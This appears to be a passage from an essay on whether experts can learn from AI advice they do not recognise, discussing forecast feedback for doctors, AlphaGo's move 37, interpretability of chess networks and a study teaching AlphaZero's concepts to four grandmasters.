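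Experts rarely get good feedback on strategic recommendations, but expectancies could partly make up for this. If each recommendation includes a forecast of what should happen in the next hour, a doctor soon gets some feedback on whether the system's assessment of the patient was right. After 50 patients, the doctor might know that the system's forecasts are reliable for blood pressure and poor for oxygen. An experiment that tests each doctor on a few written cases in one sitting would not show this benefit.

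### Good advice that experts don't recognise

The argument is hardest to defend when a system is right for reasons that experts don't know. An explanation that used only familiar cues would then have to leave out the most important reason or replace it with a familiar one that the system didn't use. Experts who trust their own recognition would reject the advice.

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised both its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, and the commentators with move 37, which turned out to be exceptionally strong.

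An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, predicts that commanders will face the same problem with AI strategies that are "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible", and suggests that more creative strategies will be harder to understand. An article in Military Strategy Magazine questions whether language models, in their present role, are suitable for planning at this level at all. Commanders have more reason than Go players to suspect that an incomprehensible plan is simply a bad one, because anyone could check AlphaGo's record of wins, and no AI has a comparable record in war.

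Some evidence suggests that strong chess programs use ideas that don't match human ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may still contain human concepts in a form that the researchers' method missed. If they don't, a description in human concepts would fit the early layers better than the deeper ones that matter more to how well the network plays.

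### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

It may be possible to teach experts such ideas instead of translating them into what experts already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games.

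The researchers first looked for concepts inside the program. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it considers worse. At each step *t* of a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a second list, *v*, that gives the preferred line (+) at least as high a score as the worse line (−) at every step:

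minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small makes most of the numbers zero, so that *v* captures one simple thing that the preferred line has more of. If AlphaZero chose a line because it avoided something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Many such concepts would be useless or already familiar to chess players. To find the useful ones, the researchers showed another AI positions that illustrated each concept and kept the concept if that AI then improved faster at similar positions. To find unfamiliar ones, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters, using 17,184 positions. In two of the network's last layers, AlphaZero's games took more independent dimensions to describe than the human games did. They searched those layers and kept only concepts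 with information specific to AlphaZero's play.

In one example position, the black king is weak, and White's queen and rooks are ready to attack it. Most players would capture a pawn or piece on that side of the board and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and starts to regroup on the other side. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, although it looks wrong because it eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to organise a defence. The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

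They then taught the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, named in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that called for one of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions. Afterwards they found more of the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

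The study had only four participants and no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. It also measured improvement by agreement with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where the program is much stronger than any grandmaster, but it would be a poor one for a treatment policy that nobody has shown to be better than doctors.

Even so, this is the most encouraging result for experts who may one day get good advice they don't recognise. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as fire officers learn from fires, without needing a list of cues or an account of the program's calculation. They could then recognise a plan that had looked wrong before, so in this case the explanation extended what the experts could recognise instead of matching what they already knew.

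This kind of teaching has to happen before the decision. The doctor whose patient has a blood pressure of 58 mmHg has no time to study 20 similar cases, but could have studied them the month before. Finding the cases is harder. A chess teacher can show that AlphaZero's move is better by playing out the alternatives, but a hospital would need a clinical trial before it taught doctors an unfamiliar way to treat sepsis.
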